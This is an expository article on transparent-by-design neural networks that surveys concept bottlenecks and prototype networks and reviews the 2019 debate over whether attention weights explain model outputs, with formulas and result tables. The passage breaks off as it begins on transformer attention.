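# Transparent-by-design neural architectures: attention weights, prototype networks and concept bottlenecks

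## What it means to build interpretability into a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird species, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training on examples sets the numbers that govern those steps, called parameters, and a large network has millions or billions of them. Anyone with access to the network can print out its parameters, but a reader could not tell from the printout why the network classified one photograph as a sparrow and another as a wren.

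Interpretability researchers try to explain why a neural network produces a given output, and they do this in two ways. Some train an ordinary network and then apply a separate method to it, which gives a post-hoc explanation. Others design the network so that one stage of its computation has a form people can read, such as a set of weights over words or a list of scores for named features. Researchers call such networks "inherently interpretable", "self-interpretable" or "transparent by design". *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) sorts them into attribution-based, function-based, concept-based, prototype-based and rule-based families.

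Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs (2026) apply the approach to language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, they describe Steerling-8B, which has a layer of human-readable concepts just before its output. They claim that the resulting loss in performance stays small and fixed as such models grow. Guide Labs built the model, so this is a developer's account of its own work.

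### What the designs have in common

Most of the computation happens in the encoder, the large learned part that turns the raw input into internal vectors. An internal vector is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents one word or one region of an image. The label predictor, at the other end of the network, is usually much simpler and turns its input into a score for each possible answer.

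Training adjusts both parts by gradient descent. The network processes some examples, and a formula called the loss, *L*, measures how wrong its outputs were. Each parameter is then changed slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss, θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ), where θ stands for the parameters and η for the step size. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The updates favor internal numbers that reduce the loss, but they don't favor numbers a person could name unless the designers build that preference into the loss or the architecture.

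Designers of transparent networks build in interpretability by adding an interpretable component between the encoder and the label predictor. The encoder receives the input and passes its output to this component, which feeds the label predictor.

In an attention network, the component is a set of attention weights. The encoder produces a vector *h*ᵢ for each word, and the weights αᵢ, which are non-negative and sum to one, set how much each vector contributes to the weighted average Σαᵢ*h*ᵢ. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) illustrates the usual interpretation of these weights with a network that answers "Where is Sandra?" from a short text. The largest weight falls on "garden", so people take it to be the word that mattered.

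A prototype network learns a set of vectors, each matching a patch of a training image, and measures how close the patches of a new image are to these vectors. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents one such network, a bird classifier called ProtoPNet. Its explanations take the form "this part of the photograph looks like that part of a known sparrow".

Concept bottleneck models first predict named features, such as wing colour or beak shape, and then predict the label from those predictions. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the network as *ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* turns the image *x* into concept scores and *f* turns the scores into the label *ŷ*. A person who notices a wrong score can overwrite it and have *f* recompute the label.

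The label predictor receives a different input in each design. In the concept model, it receives only the concept scores, and in ProtoPNet, only the similarity scores. In an attention network, it receives the weighted average, which depends on the vectors *h*ᵢ as well as the weights, so two inputs with identical weights can lead to quite different outputs.

The encoder, however, stays opaque in all of them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls the encoder of an ordinary network "often opaque and difficult to analyze", and describes the concept model as the same kind of network with a concept head (a part that predicts a concept from internal vectors) attached. To identify bird species, Koh and colleagues used Inception-v3, a large existing image network, to produce the concept scores and a single linear layer to turn them into a species, so the readable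 step comes after nearly all of the computation.

### Transparency and explanation after the fact

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He separated two things that the word covered, transparency ("how does the model work?") and post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?").

Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model has *simulatability* if a person could use the input and parameters to work through every calculation in reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Researchers can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but they cannot prove this for deep networks.

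By this standard, the designers of a network with an interpretable component claim fairly little. Nobody can simulate the encoder by hand, and the training is ordinary gradient descent. The designers offer only decomposability, and only for the last stage of the network. Even that stage may be large. The bird model of Koh and colleagues has 112 concept scores and 200 species, so its label predictor has 22,400 weights. Each weight has a meaning ("a black wing counts this much towards crow"), but no one will hold them all in mind. Lipton made the same point about linear models and rule lists, which can grow so large that a compact neural network is easier to follow. He also warned that meaningful-looking weights are fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

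Lipton did not dismiss post-hoc explanation either. He noted that people explain their own decisions this way, and that they may decide by one process and explain by another. But he warned that developers could tune explanations until they satisfy the audience. He compared this to university admissions, where officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" to explain decisions that hid racial or gender discrimination.

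He did not regard the division as absolute, and prototypes show why. One post-hoc technique on his list takes a trained network and retrieves the training examples whose internal vectors are closest to the new input's. The result could look much like ProtoPNet's explanation, but ProtoPNet computes its output from the comparison, whereas the retrieved examples play no part in the network's output.

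### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

For some researchers, that difference in wiring determines which models should be used. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts and hospitals should use inherently interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. Rudin defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or a trade secret.

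Her central argument is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because it is a second, simpler model that approximates the original. If it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. Users usually cannot tell where the explanation is wrong. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misleads them in the other 10% of cases.

Agreement on outputs isn't enough either, because the second model may compute them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race helped to reproduce the scores, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race could approximate scores calculated without it. Rudin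 thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race.

Rudin calls the widely assumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data whose columns already mean something. A rule list from her group predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. She reports that on data from Broward County, Florida, these rules did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She also argues that a finite dataset often admits many reasonably accurate models (a "Rashomon set"), and that a large enough set probably contains a simple one. This is a reason to look for a simple model, though she presents it only as a conjecture.

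The argument is strongest for tabular data such as ages and prior offences, where each variable has a clear meaning. A pixel has no such meaning, and Rudin concedes that computer vision lacks a clear definition of interpretability. For images, she proposes the prototype network, which she helped to develop. She writes that its explanations "are the actual computations of the model", which is correct for the similarity scores. But a reader can follow the whole rule list, and can follow the prototype network only from the similarity scores onwards. Rudin objects to heat maps of important pixels because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. Similarity scores have much the same limitation, since they show that two patches are close in the encoder's numbers but not in what respect they are similar.

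### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions with them, although no highlight had anything to do with the model's reasoning. So neither human approval nor improved human performance is evidence of faithfulness. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a judge who believes it shows how a risk score was produced.

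They apply this to Rudin's preferred models as well. In their view, calling a model inherently interpretable doesn't prove that it is, and its explanations have to pass the same tests as those of any post-hoc method before anyone relies on them. They cite attention as a cautionary example, since researchers had treated it as inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on that.

The tests also have weaknesses. One assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that gives different explanations for models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter's 2019 work on attention drew on this idea. The assumption is strong, and the COMPAS example casts doubt on it, because a score based on race and a score based on age and criminal record might agree about nearly everyone. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves doubted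 that any explanation would ever meet a strict standard of faithfulness, because every explanation simplifies. They proposed instead to assess how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

Researchers have not settled how to measure those degrees. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose, for example, that a classifier adds 0.6 to a film review's "positive" score if the review contains "excellent", "superb" or both, and 0.3 if it contains "funny". A review with all three words scores 0.9. One explanation picks out "excellent", the other "funny". A test that deletes the chosen word favors "funny", because deleting it lowers the score to 0.6, while deleting "excellent" changes nothing. A test that keeps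 only the chosen word favors "excellent", which scores 0.6 alone, compared with 0.3 for "funny".

| Test | "excellent" | "funny" | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: fall in score when only the chosen word remains (lower is better) | 0.3 | 0.6 | "excellent" |
| Comprehensiveness: fall in score when the chosen word is deleted (higher is better) | 0 | 0.3 | "funny" |

Neither test contains an error. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is not fully defined until someone states what the explanation is meant to show about the model. Their analysis covers explanations that score or select parts of the input, though they think it may extend to other kinds.

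### Three questions for every case

The architecture of an interpretable component guarantees that the component's numbers enter into the output, but not that the labels people attach to them, such as "importance" or "yellow bill", are accurate. This suggests three questions, and an invented bird classifier can show how each could have an unfavourable answer. In this example, harbour finches have a yellow bill and a white ring around the eye, and hill finches have neither. In one photograph the bill is clearly visible but the eye is in shadow. The network reports "yellow bill 0.93, eye-ring 0.05" and outputs "harbour finch".

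A component may not represent what its label describes. Most photographs of harbour finches show water, so the encoder may have learned to produce a high "yellow bill" score from the water. One could check by painting the bill grey in the image. If the score stays at 0.93, the label is false, even if the score usually matches the bill's colour. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports, based on post-hoc methods, that the concepts in such models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

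*Does the output depend only on that meaning?* Suppose we add a third species, the reed finch, which has an equally yellow bill but no eye-ring. When the eye is in shadow, the two named features cannot distinguish it from a harbour finch. If the network still consistently classifies such photographs correctly, the label predictor must be receiving other information. For example, training may have settled the bill score near 0.93 for harbour finches and near 0.98 for reed finches, so that the small difference identifies the species. Researchers call this leakage. The score still tracks yellow bills, but "because the bill is yellow" is only part of the reason for the output.

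*Could a different reading of the component have gone with the same output?* In the example with the two original species, the label predictor might add the two scores and output "harbour finch" when the sum exceeds 0.5. If the scores were swapped, so that the bill got 0.05 and the eye-ring 0.93, the sum would still be 0.98 and the output would be the same, but a birdwatcher would take the eye-ring, rather than the bill, as the reason. Anyone can type in other numbers by hand, so how much this counts against the first reading depends on whether a trained network would ever produce the second. Concept scores leave limited room for this, because a score of 0.93 for an eye-ring that nobody can see is a mistake. The question matters most for attention weights, because they have no correct value to check against.

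## The 2019 dispute over attention weights as explanations

By 2019, attention layers were standard in neural networks that process text, and researchers often published the weights as a heat map, with the most heavily weighted words in the darkest colour. Readers took the dark words to be the reason for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, wrote that as far as they knew nobody had formally tested this assumption, and their experiments gave evidence against it. Their criticism also applied to an earlier paper, co-written by Wallace, that presented a form of attention as interpretable.

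Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently reached a similar conclusion by another method. Later that year, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They had already posted some of their objections on a blog, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the discussion that followed. As the double negative in the reply's title indicates, Wiegreffe and Pinter claimed only that the experiments had failed to show that attention doesn't explain an output, not that it always does.

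### How the classifier works

The dispute centred on classifiers that read a text and choose between two labels, such as "negative" and "positive" for a film review. The network first replaces each word with a vector *e*ᵢ, a list of a few hundred numbers from a learned table. An encoder then turns these vectors into hidden states, one per word. The encoder in most of the experiments was a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory), which reads the text once in each direction and updates a running summary at every word:

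*f*ᵢ = LSTM(*e*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ₋₁), from left to right

*b*ᵢ = LSTM′(*e*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ₊₁), from right to left

*h*ᵢ = [*f*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ]

LSTM and LSTM′ are two small networks with separate parameters. The hidden state *h*ᵢ is simply the two summaries joined end to end.

The attention layer gives each hidden state a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into the attention weights αᵢ:

*s*ᵢ = *v* · tanh(*Wh*ᵢ)

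αᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Training sets the matrix *W* and the vector *v*, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Because of the exponential, a state that scores 3 points more than another gets about 20 times its weight. Finally, the label predictor takes the weighted average of the hidden states and turns it into a probability:

*ŷ* = σ(θ · Σᵢ αᵢ*h*ᵢ)

Here θ is another learned vector, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An output of 0.01 means the network assigns a 99% probability to the review being negative.

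The heat map displays αᵢ on top of word *i*, but the network multiplies αᵢ by *h*ᵢ, which also contains information about other words. Its summary *f*ᵢ is computed from word *i* and every earlier word, and *b*ᵢ from word *i* and every later one. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, illustrate this with a vector for "movie" that is only 80% "movie" and takes the rest from "the" and "good". If that vector gets a high weight, reporting that the word "movie" was important would be misleading. Both sides accepted this point, which explains much of what the experiments found.

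### Comparing the weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, they should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word matters. One is the gradient, |∂*ŷ*/∂*x*ᵢ|, where *x*ᵢ is the input entry for word *i*. It measures how fast the output changes with a very small change in the word's presence. They held the attention weights fixed when computing it, so each word kept the attention shown in the heat map.

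Their other measure, leave-one-out, deletes word *i*, runs the network again and records how far the output moves. They measured the movement by *total variation distance*, which for two sets of label probabilities is

TVD(*ŷ*₁, *ŷ*₂) = ½ Σⱼ |*ŷ*₁ⱼ − *ŷ*₂ⱼ|.

With two labels, this distance is the change in either label's probability. If deleting a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.83, the distance is 0.07.

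They used Kendall's τ to compare two rankings of the same words. It is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that both rankings put about two in three pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.65 means about five in six.

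The averages below come from four of their datasets. The two figures in each cell belong to the two labels, in the order given.

| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (negative / positive) | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball / hockey) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| AG News (world / business) | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
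| Diabetes, from hospital discharge summaries (no / yes) | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |

The averaging encoder in the middle column processes each word separately, so *h*ᵢ contains information only about word *i*. Agreement rises sharply on every dataset, even though the attention layer works the same way. Jain and Wallace therefore suspected that the BiLSTM was more at fault than attention. Its states may contain information from the whole text, but the weights computed from them are displayed over single words.

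A low τ may also come from noise. Most words in a 179-word review hardly matter, and two measures could rank those words in arbitrary order while agreeing perfectly on the three or four that do. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but replied that such noise should equally have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2, except on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The noise should also have lowered the averaging encoder's figures. This is a good answer to the charge that noise explains everything, but they conceded that agreement on the top few words remained possible. They also did not regard gradients as the truth about importance, and they said that how high the correlation should be was subjective.

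### Shuffling and replacing the weights

Jain and Wallace next changed only the attention weights, keeping the text and the hidden states fixed. They reasoned that if the network classified a review as negative *because* it attended to "waste", then attending to other words should have changed the output.

In their first test, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled each text's attention weights across its positions 100 times, recomputed the model's output after each shuffle, and took the median change. For many texts, the median change was close to zero even though one word had been heavily weighted.

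They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the output alone. To measure the difference between two sets of weights, they used the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. It compares each set with the average of the two, *m* = (α₁ + α₂)/2:

JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁ ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(α₂ ‖ *m*), where KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

The divergence is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when no word has weight in both. The search maximised this divergence while allowing the output to change by at most ε, set at 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. In practice, it used a gradient method with a heavy penalty for exceeding ε. It looked for several alternative sets of weights at once and also rewarded differences between them.

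Jain and Wallace's best-known example is a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The trained network put most of its attention on "waste" and output 0.01. The search found weights that concentrated on "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the output, so the first heat map would mislead a reader. Over whole datasets, the search often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. Divergence tended to be lower in texts with one dominant weight, but only weakly.

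Jain and Wallace regarded the positive cases in the Diabetes data as an exception. When the network predicted diabetes from a discharge summary, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace conjectured that a few words in these summaries indicate diabetes almost unmistakably, and that the prediction fails if the network does not attend to them. The weights were easy to replace for patients without diabetes, whose summaries contain no such words.

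### Two sets of weights with one output

A small invented example shows how such replacements are possible. Suppose the input is the three words "what a waste", each hidden state has two numbers, and θ = (−1, −1). The label predictor then uses only one number from each state, θ·*h*ᵢ, and averages these numbers using the attention weights.

| Word | *h*ᵢ | θ·*h*ᵢ | First weights | Second weights |
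|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | (1, 3) | −4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| a | (4, 2) | −6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| waste | (2, 3) | −5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Weighted average of θ·*h*ᵢ | | | −5 | −5 |

The first set of weights gives 0.1 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−6) + 0.8 × (−5) = −5, and the second gives 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−6) = −5. The output is σ(−5), or about 0.007, in both cases. The first heat map shows "waste" in the darkest colour, and the second leaves it blank. The divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.42.

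The word "a" can push the output towards "negative" because the encoder also reads the text from right to left. It reaches "a" just after "waste", so the hidden state at "a" may contain nearly as much negative sentiment as the state at "waste". With an encoder that handles each word separately, the three numbers might instead be 0, 0 and −6.25. The first set of weights would still produce −5, but the second set would produce 0, raising the output from 0.007 to 0.5.

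Longer texts leave much more room to change the weights. A typical IMDB review has 179 weights, which must meet only two conditions: they must sum to one and produce the required average. The threshold allows further changes when the network is confident, because σ is nearly flat at its ends. If the average starts at −5, it can rise to −4.1 before the output moves by 0.01, and it can fall without limit. So some of the replacements that Jain and Wallace found follow from averaging many numbers into one, and would exist for almost any network that spreads its evidence over many states.

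### Erasing hidden states

Serrano and Smith held attention to a lower standard. They checked only whether the weights rank the *hidden states* by their effect on the output, ignoring how the encoder had changed the words. They set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the label predictor. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

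Serrano and Smith trained classifiers to sort Yahoo questions into ten topics and to predict the ratings of IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews, with five or ten possible ratings. In most of the results they reported in detail, the attention layer weighted sentences rather than words. They compared erasing the sentence with the highest weight to erasing a different sentence chosen at random. In 12.2% of IMDB reviews, the predicted rating changed only when the highest-weighted sentence was erased, and in 1.4% it changed only when the random one was. The corresponding figures for Yahoo were 8.7% and 1.3%. The highest-weighted sentence therefore does tend to matter more than a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the prediction. They found this startling because these networks typically weighted ten sentences or fewer. They thought it was partly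 because several sentences in a document can each be enough to settle its topic.

They next erased states one after another, from the highest weight down, until the prediction changed. If the weights are a good guide to importance, this should take few erasures. They compared the attention order with a random order and with an order based on the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. The attention order usually needed fewer erasures than the random order, but often needed more than the gradient order. In each of the 16 networks with an encoder that mixed neighbouring words or sentences, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

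The invented example can also show why. If *L* is the weighted average of the numbers θ·*h*ᵢ, then erasing state *k* and rescaling the rest changes *L* by

αₖ(*L* − θ·*h*ₖ) / (1 − αₖ).

The effect of erasing a state depends on both its weight and how far its number is from the average. "Waste" has a weight of 0.8 and a number exactly equal to the average, so erasing it changes nothing. (The second set of weights in the table is what remains after this erasure.) Erasing "what", with a weight of 0.1, changes *L* by about 0.11. An attention weight determines how much of a state enters the average, but not the direction in which the state pushes the output. The gradient includes that direction, which gave it an advantage in this test. Serrano and Smith used the gradient order to show that smaller sets of decisive states existed than those found using attention weights, without treating that order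 as the correct one.

The encoder mattered a lot here too. In networks that weighted words directly, predictions changed much sooner with an encoder that mixed in only two neighbours on each side than with a recurrent encoder that read the whole text. Without any encoder, predictions changed sooner still, and attention ranked the states about as well as the gradient did, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it.

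### The objections to replacing weights by hand

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and left them alone. They attacked the experiments with shuffled and replaced weights, on two grounds.

They first objected that attention weights depend on the rest of the network. The attention layer computes them from the hidden states, using parameters trained together with the encoder and the label predictor, so each part depends on the others. Jain and Wallace had replaced the computed weights with others, separately for each text. No network had produced the "was" heat map, and it was unclear whether one could. Jain and Wallace had already noted that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their replacement weights.

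They also objected that attention scores provide "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". If a review contains several signs that the writer disliked the film, a heat map that marks one of them is not false just because another map could have marked a different one. This objection has some force when the second map also marks real evidence, but little when it marks "was", although the hidden state at that word may contain traces of the "waste" that comes later in the review. Jain and Wallace had anticipated the objection in part. They thought that a model ought to highlight all the good reasons for its prediction, but allowed that others might be satisfied with a sufficient one.

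Wiegreffe and Pinter then considered how to run the experiments fairly. In their conference talk, they gave three conditions for treating attention as a faithful explanation: attention should be necessary for good performance, it should be hard to manipulate, and the weights should be useful outside the network that produced them.

To test the first condition, they retrained the classifiers with all attention weights fixed at the same value and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. On AG News the score was 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with learned ones, and on 20 Newsgroups it was 0.934 and 0.942. If a network does as well without learned attention, shuffling the weights will have little effect on its output, so they dropped both news datasets as useless for the debate. This also removed the lowest correlations in the table above, those for 20 Newsgroups. On Diabetes,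 by contrast, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. It fell by 0.023 on IMDB and by 0.009 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews. They called these two film datasets borderline and kept them.

The result is less useful to anyone who wants to use heat maps. If attention contributes almost nothing on AG News, a heat map of an AG News article does not explain much, and a reader cannot tell from the map whether it came from a dataset where attention matters.

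They also trained each classifier eight times from different random starting values to measure how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it. Attention was surprisingly stable on SST, but it varied widely between runs on the negative cases in the Diabetes data, which made the replacement weights Jain and Wallace found for those cases look less remarkable. This variation is also a problem for defenders of attention, since Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves wrote that weights might be bad for explanation if trained models can differ in them while making similar predictions.

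### An adversary that had to be trained

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to imitate the original's outputs while attending to different words. They called it an adversary, and its loss for each text was

*L* = TVD(*ŷ*ₐ, *ŷ*ᵦ) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ αᵦ),

where *a* stands for the adversary and *b* for the original. The first term penalises any difference in output. The second has a minus sign, so it rewards a difference in attention, and λ sets the size of the reward. A single set of parameters had to work for every text, which is much harder than adjusting one heat map at a time.

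They succeeded in training such networks. On IMDB, with λ at 0.0008, the adversary's attention diverged from the original's by 0.405 on average, and its outputs differed by 0.014. Its F1 score was 0.906, against the original's 0.902. They found comparable adversaries for Diabetes, SST and a second hospital task, on types of anemia, with divergences between 0.41 and 0.51.

Greater divergence lowered the F1 score more on some datasets than on others. When Wiegreffe and Pinter raised λ to 0.001 for Diabetes, the divergence reached 0.646 but the F1 score dropped to 0.690. The same setting on IMDB produced a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905 and an average difference in output of only 0.022. On SST they could increase the divergence almost as much as they liked. They admitted that most of these results support the view that attention is easy to manipulate. But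 they argued that replacing the weights separately for each text had made it look easier than it is, and called that earlier impression "a considerable exaggeration". In their example, a review with the words "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", weights replaced by hand could all go to one arbitrary word, whereas the trained adversary still spread noticeable weight over several.

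The trained adversary is stronger evidence than the hand-made weights in one respect, because a real network computes its attention weights from the text. It is weaker in another, because the adversary has its own encoder and label predictor. It may therefore reach the same outputs in a different way, and each heat map could be faithful to its own network. The adversary counts against the original heat map only if we assume that networks with the same predictions reach them in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg later spelled out. Jain and Wallace did not need this assumption because they changed the weights inside a single network.

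### Using the weights to guide a simpler network

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested their third condition with a simpler classifier. They replaced the BiLSTM with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each word separately and averages the words using weights supplied from outside. They reasoned that if the original network's attention marks words that matter, its weights should help a classifier that cannot use context. The table gives F1 scores.

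| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the original network's weights helped the MLP more than the weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were much worse on every dataset except Anemia, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed the Anemia result to the dataset's large share of positive cases, which tend to contain a few strongly indicative words, and to the adversary's attention staying closer to the original's than it did on the other datasets. They took the table as evidence that an attention layer learns real information about which words matter through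 ordinary training, and that an adversary loses this information.

This is their best evidence that trained weights are not arbitrary, but it shows only that the weights are useful to a different network, which is a narrower conclusion than faithfulness. Words that are good evidence for diabetes will help any classifier, whether or not the BiLSTM based its prediction on them. The weights could also help because the network that computed them had processed the whole text. It could in principle put its weight on pleasant words whenever it had classified a review as positive, and the MLP would then receive that classification along with the weights.

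The last row can also support the critics' case. The adversary was accurate on IMDB as a complete network, but its heat maps were a worse guide to the words than no guide at all. Someone who looked only at its accuracy and neat heat maps would have had no warning of this.

### A later test with mutual information

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, re-examined the question using most of the same datasets. Like Serrano and Smith, they examined the hidden states rather than the words. They ranked the hidden states in each text by attention weight and pooled states of the same rank across all texts. They then estimated the mutual information between each pool and the network's output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If attention weights show which states matter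 most to the output, the top-ranked pool should contain the most information about it.

The two orders mostly agreed for the BiLSTM with the attention described above. Their correlation, measured by a version of τ that gives more weight to the top ranks, averaged 0.92. Across all encoders, the average was 0.80 for this attention and only 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention, which computes its scores by a simpler formula. Wen and colleagues also froze the hidden states and trained a new attention layer on top of them, and the correlation held or improved. When they froze the attention weights and retrained the rest, the correlation fell, drastically on some datasets. So the attention layer had learned to find the informative states, rather than the encoder moving information to wherever the weights happened to be high.

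They found that when several weights were nearly equal, their order meant little, which limits how heat maps can be read. A variant of softmax that produces more uneven weights raised the correlation or left it unchanged in 85 of 99 combinations of network and dataset.

Wen and colleagues then repeated the measurement on adversaries trained with the loss from 2019. The correlation dropped by no more than 0.09 on any dataset, which they took as a sign that attention is robust. But the adversaries' attention differed greatly from the original networks', with a divergence of 0.664 on AG News, so two very different heat maps passed the same test. Both may be accurate about their own networks. That offers some reassurance to a developer studying one network, but not to a reader who hopes the dark words reveal why a text deserves its label. Because of the pooling, the test also measures averages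 over a dataset and can't establish whether the heat map of any one text is right. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that they had connected the output to the hidden states, but not to the words of the input.

### What each side meant by explanation

Much of the disagreement came from different ideas of what a heat map is for. Jain and Wallace required an explanation to faithfully identify the words responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that other researchers ask only for a plausible story, like those people tell about their own past decisions. A second plausible story about an output doesn't refute the first, so the experiments with replaced weights are irrelevant to that use of attention. Testing it would require asking people whether the heat maps convince them, which Jain and Wallace had not done.

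Under the strict definition of explanation, the two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that if very different weights can accompany the same prediction, analysing attention does not reveal how the network gets from input to output. They confirmed that trained networks with such weights exist for some tasks, and advised caution to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". Jain and Wallace had limited their claim mostly to recurrent encoders with standard attention, and had reported that simple encoders did much better. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not answer Jain and Wallace's correlation results, or the basic problem that a heat map assigns a weight to one word when it belongs to a mixture of words. They did establish that hand-made weights exaggerate how easily attention can vary, that some of the original datasets could not test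 the claim, and that trained weights contain information about which words matter. In 2020 they advised researchers to run the tests on their own model and task, because the results had differed so much between datasets.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the debate had left the purpose of attention-based explanations too vague. They found that most researchers who used attention as an explanation wanted to know which input words were most relevant to a prediction, and that the implied reader was a developer of the model. For that purpose they recommended post-hoc saliency methods, which score the input words directly, over attention weights.

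The dispute prompted enough further work that Bibal, Cardon and colleagues published an introduction to it, *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022). By then the original opponents, Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace, had written *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) together. Its title refers to faithfulness, the property both sides had found missing from the heat maps.

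## Attention weights in transformers and large language models

The classifiers in the 2019 dispute had one attention layer, which produced a single set of weights just before the output. Large language models use the transformer, which stacks many attention layers. Each layer contains several heads, which are attention mechanisms that run in parallel with separate parameters. The base version of BERT, a text-reading transformer that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Every head computes a weight for each pair of positions, so a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) produces about 38 million weights. A single published heat map therefore shows one of the 144 heads or an average of several.

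### From one layer to many

A head first multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. It compares queries with keys to set the weights, and then uses the weights to average the values:

αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*ₖ)

*o*ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

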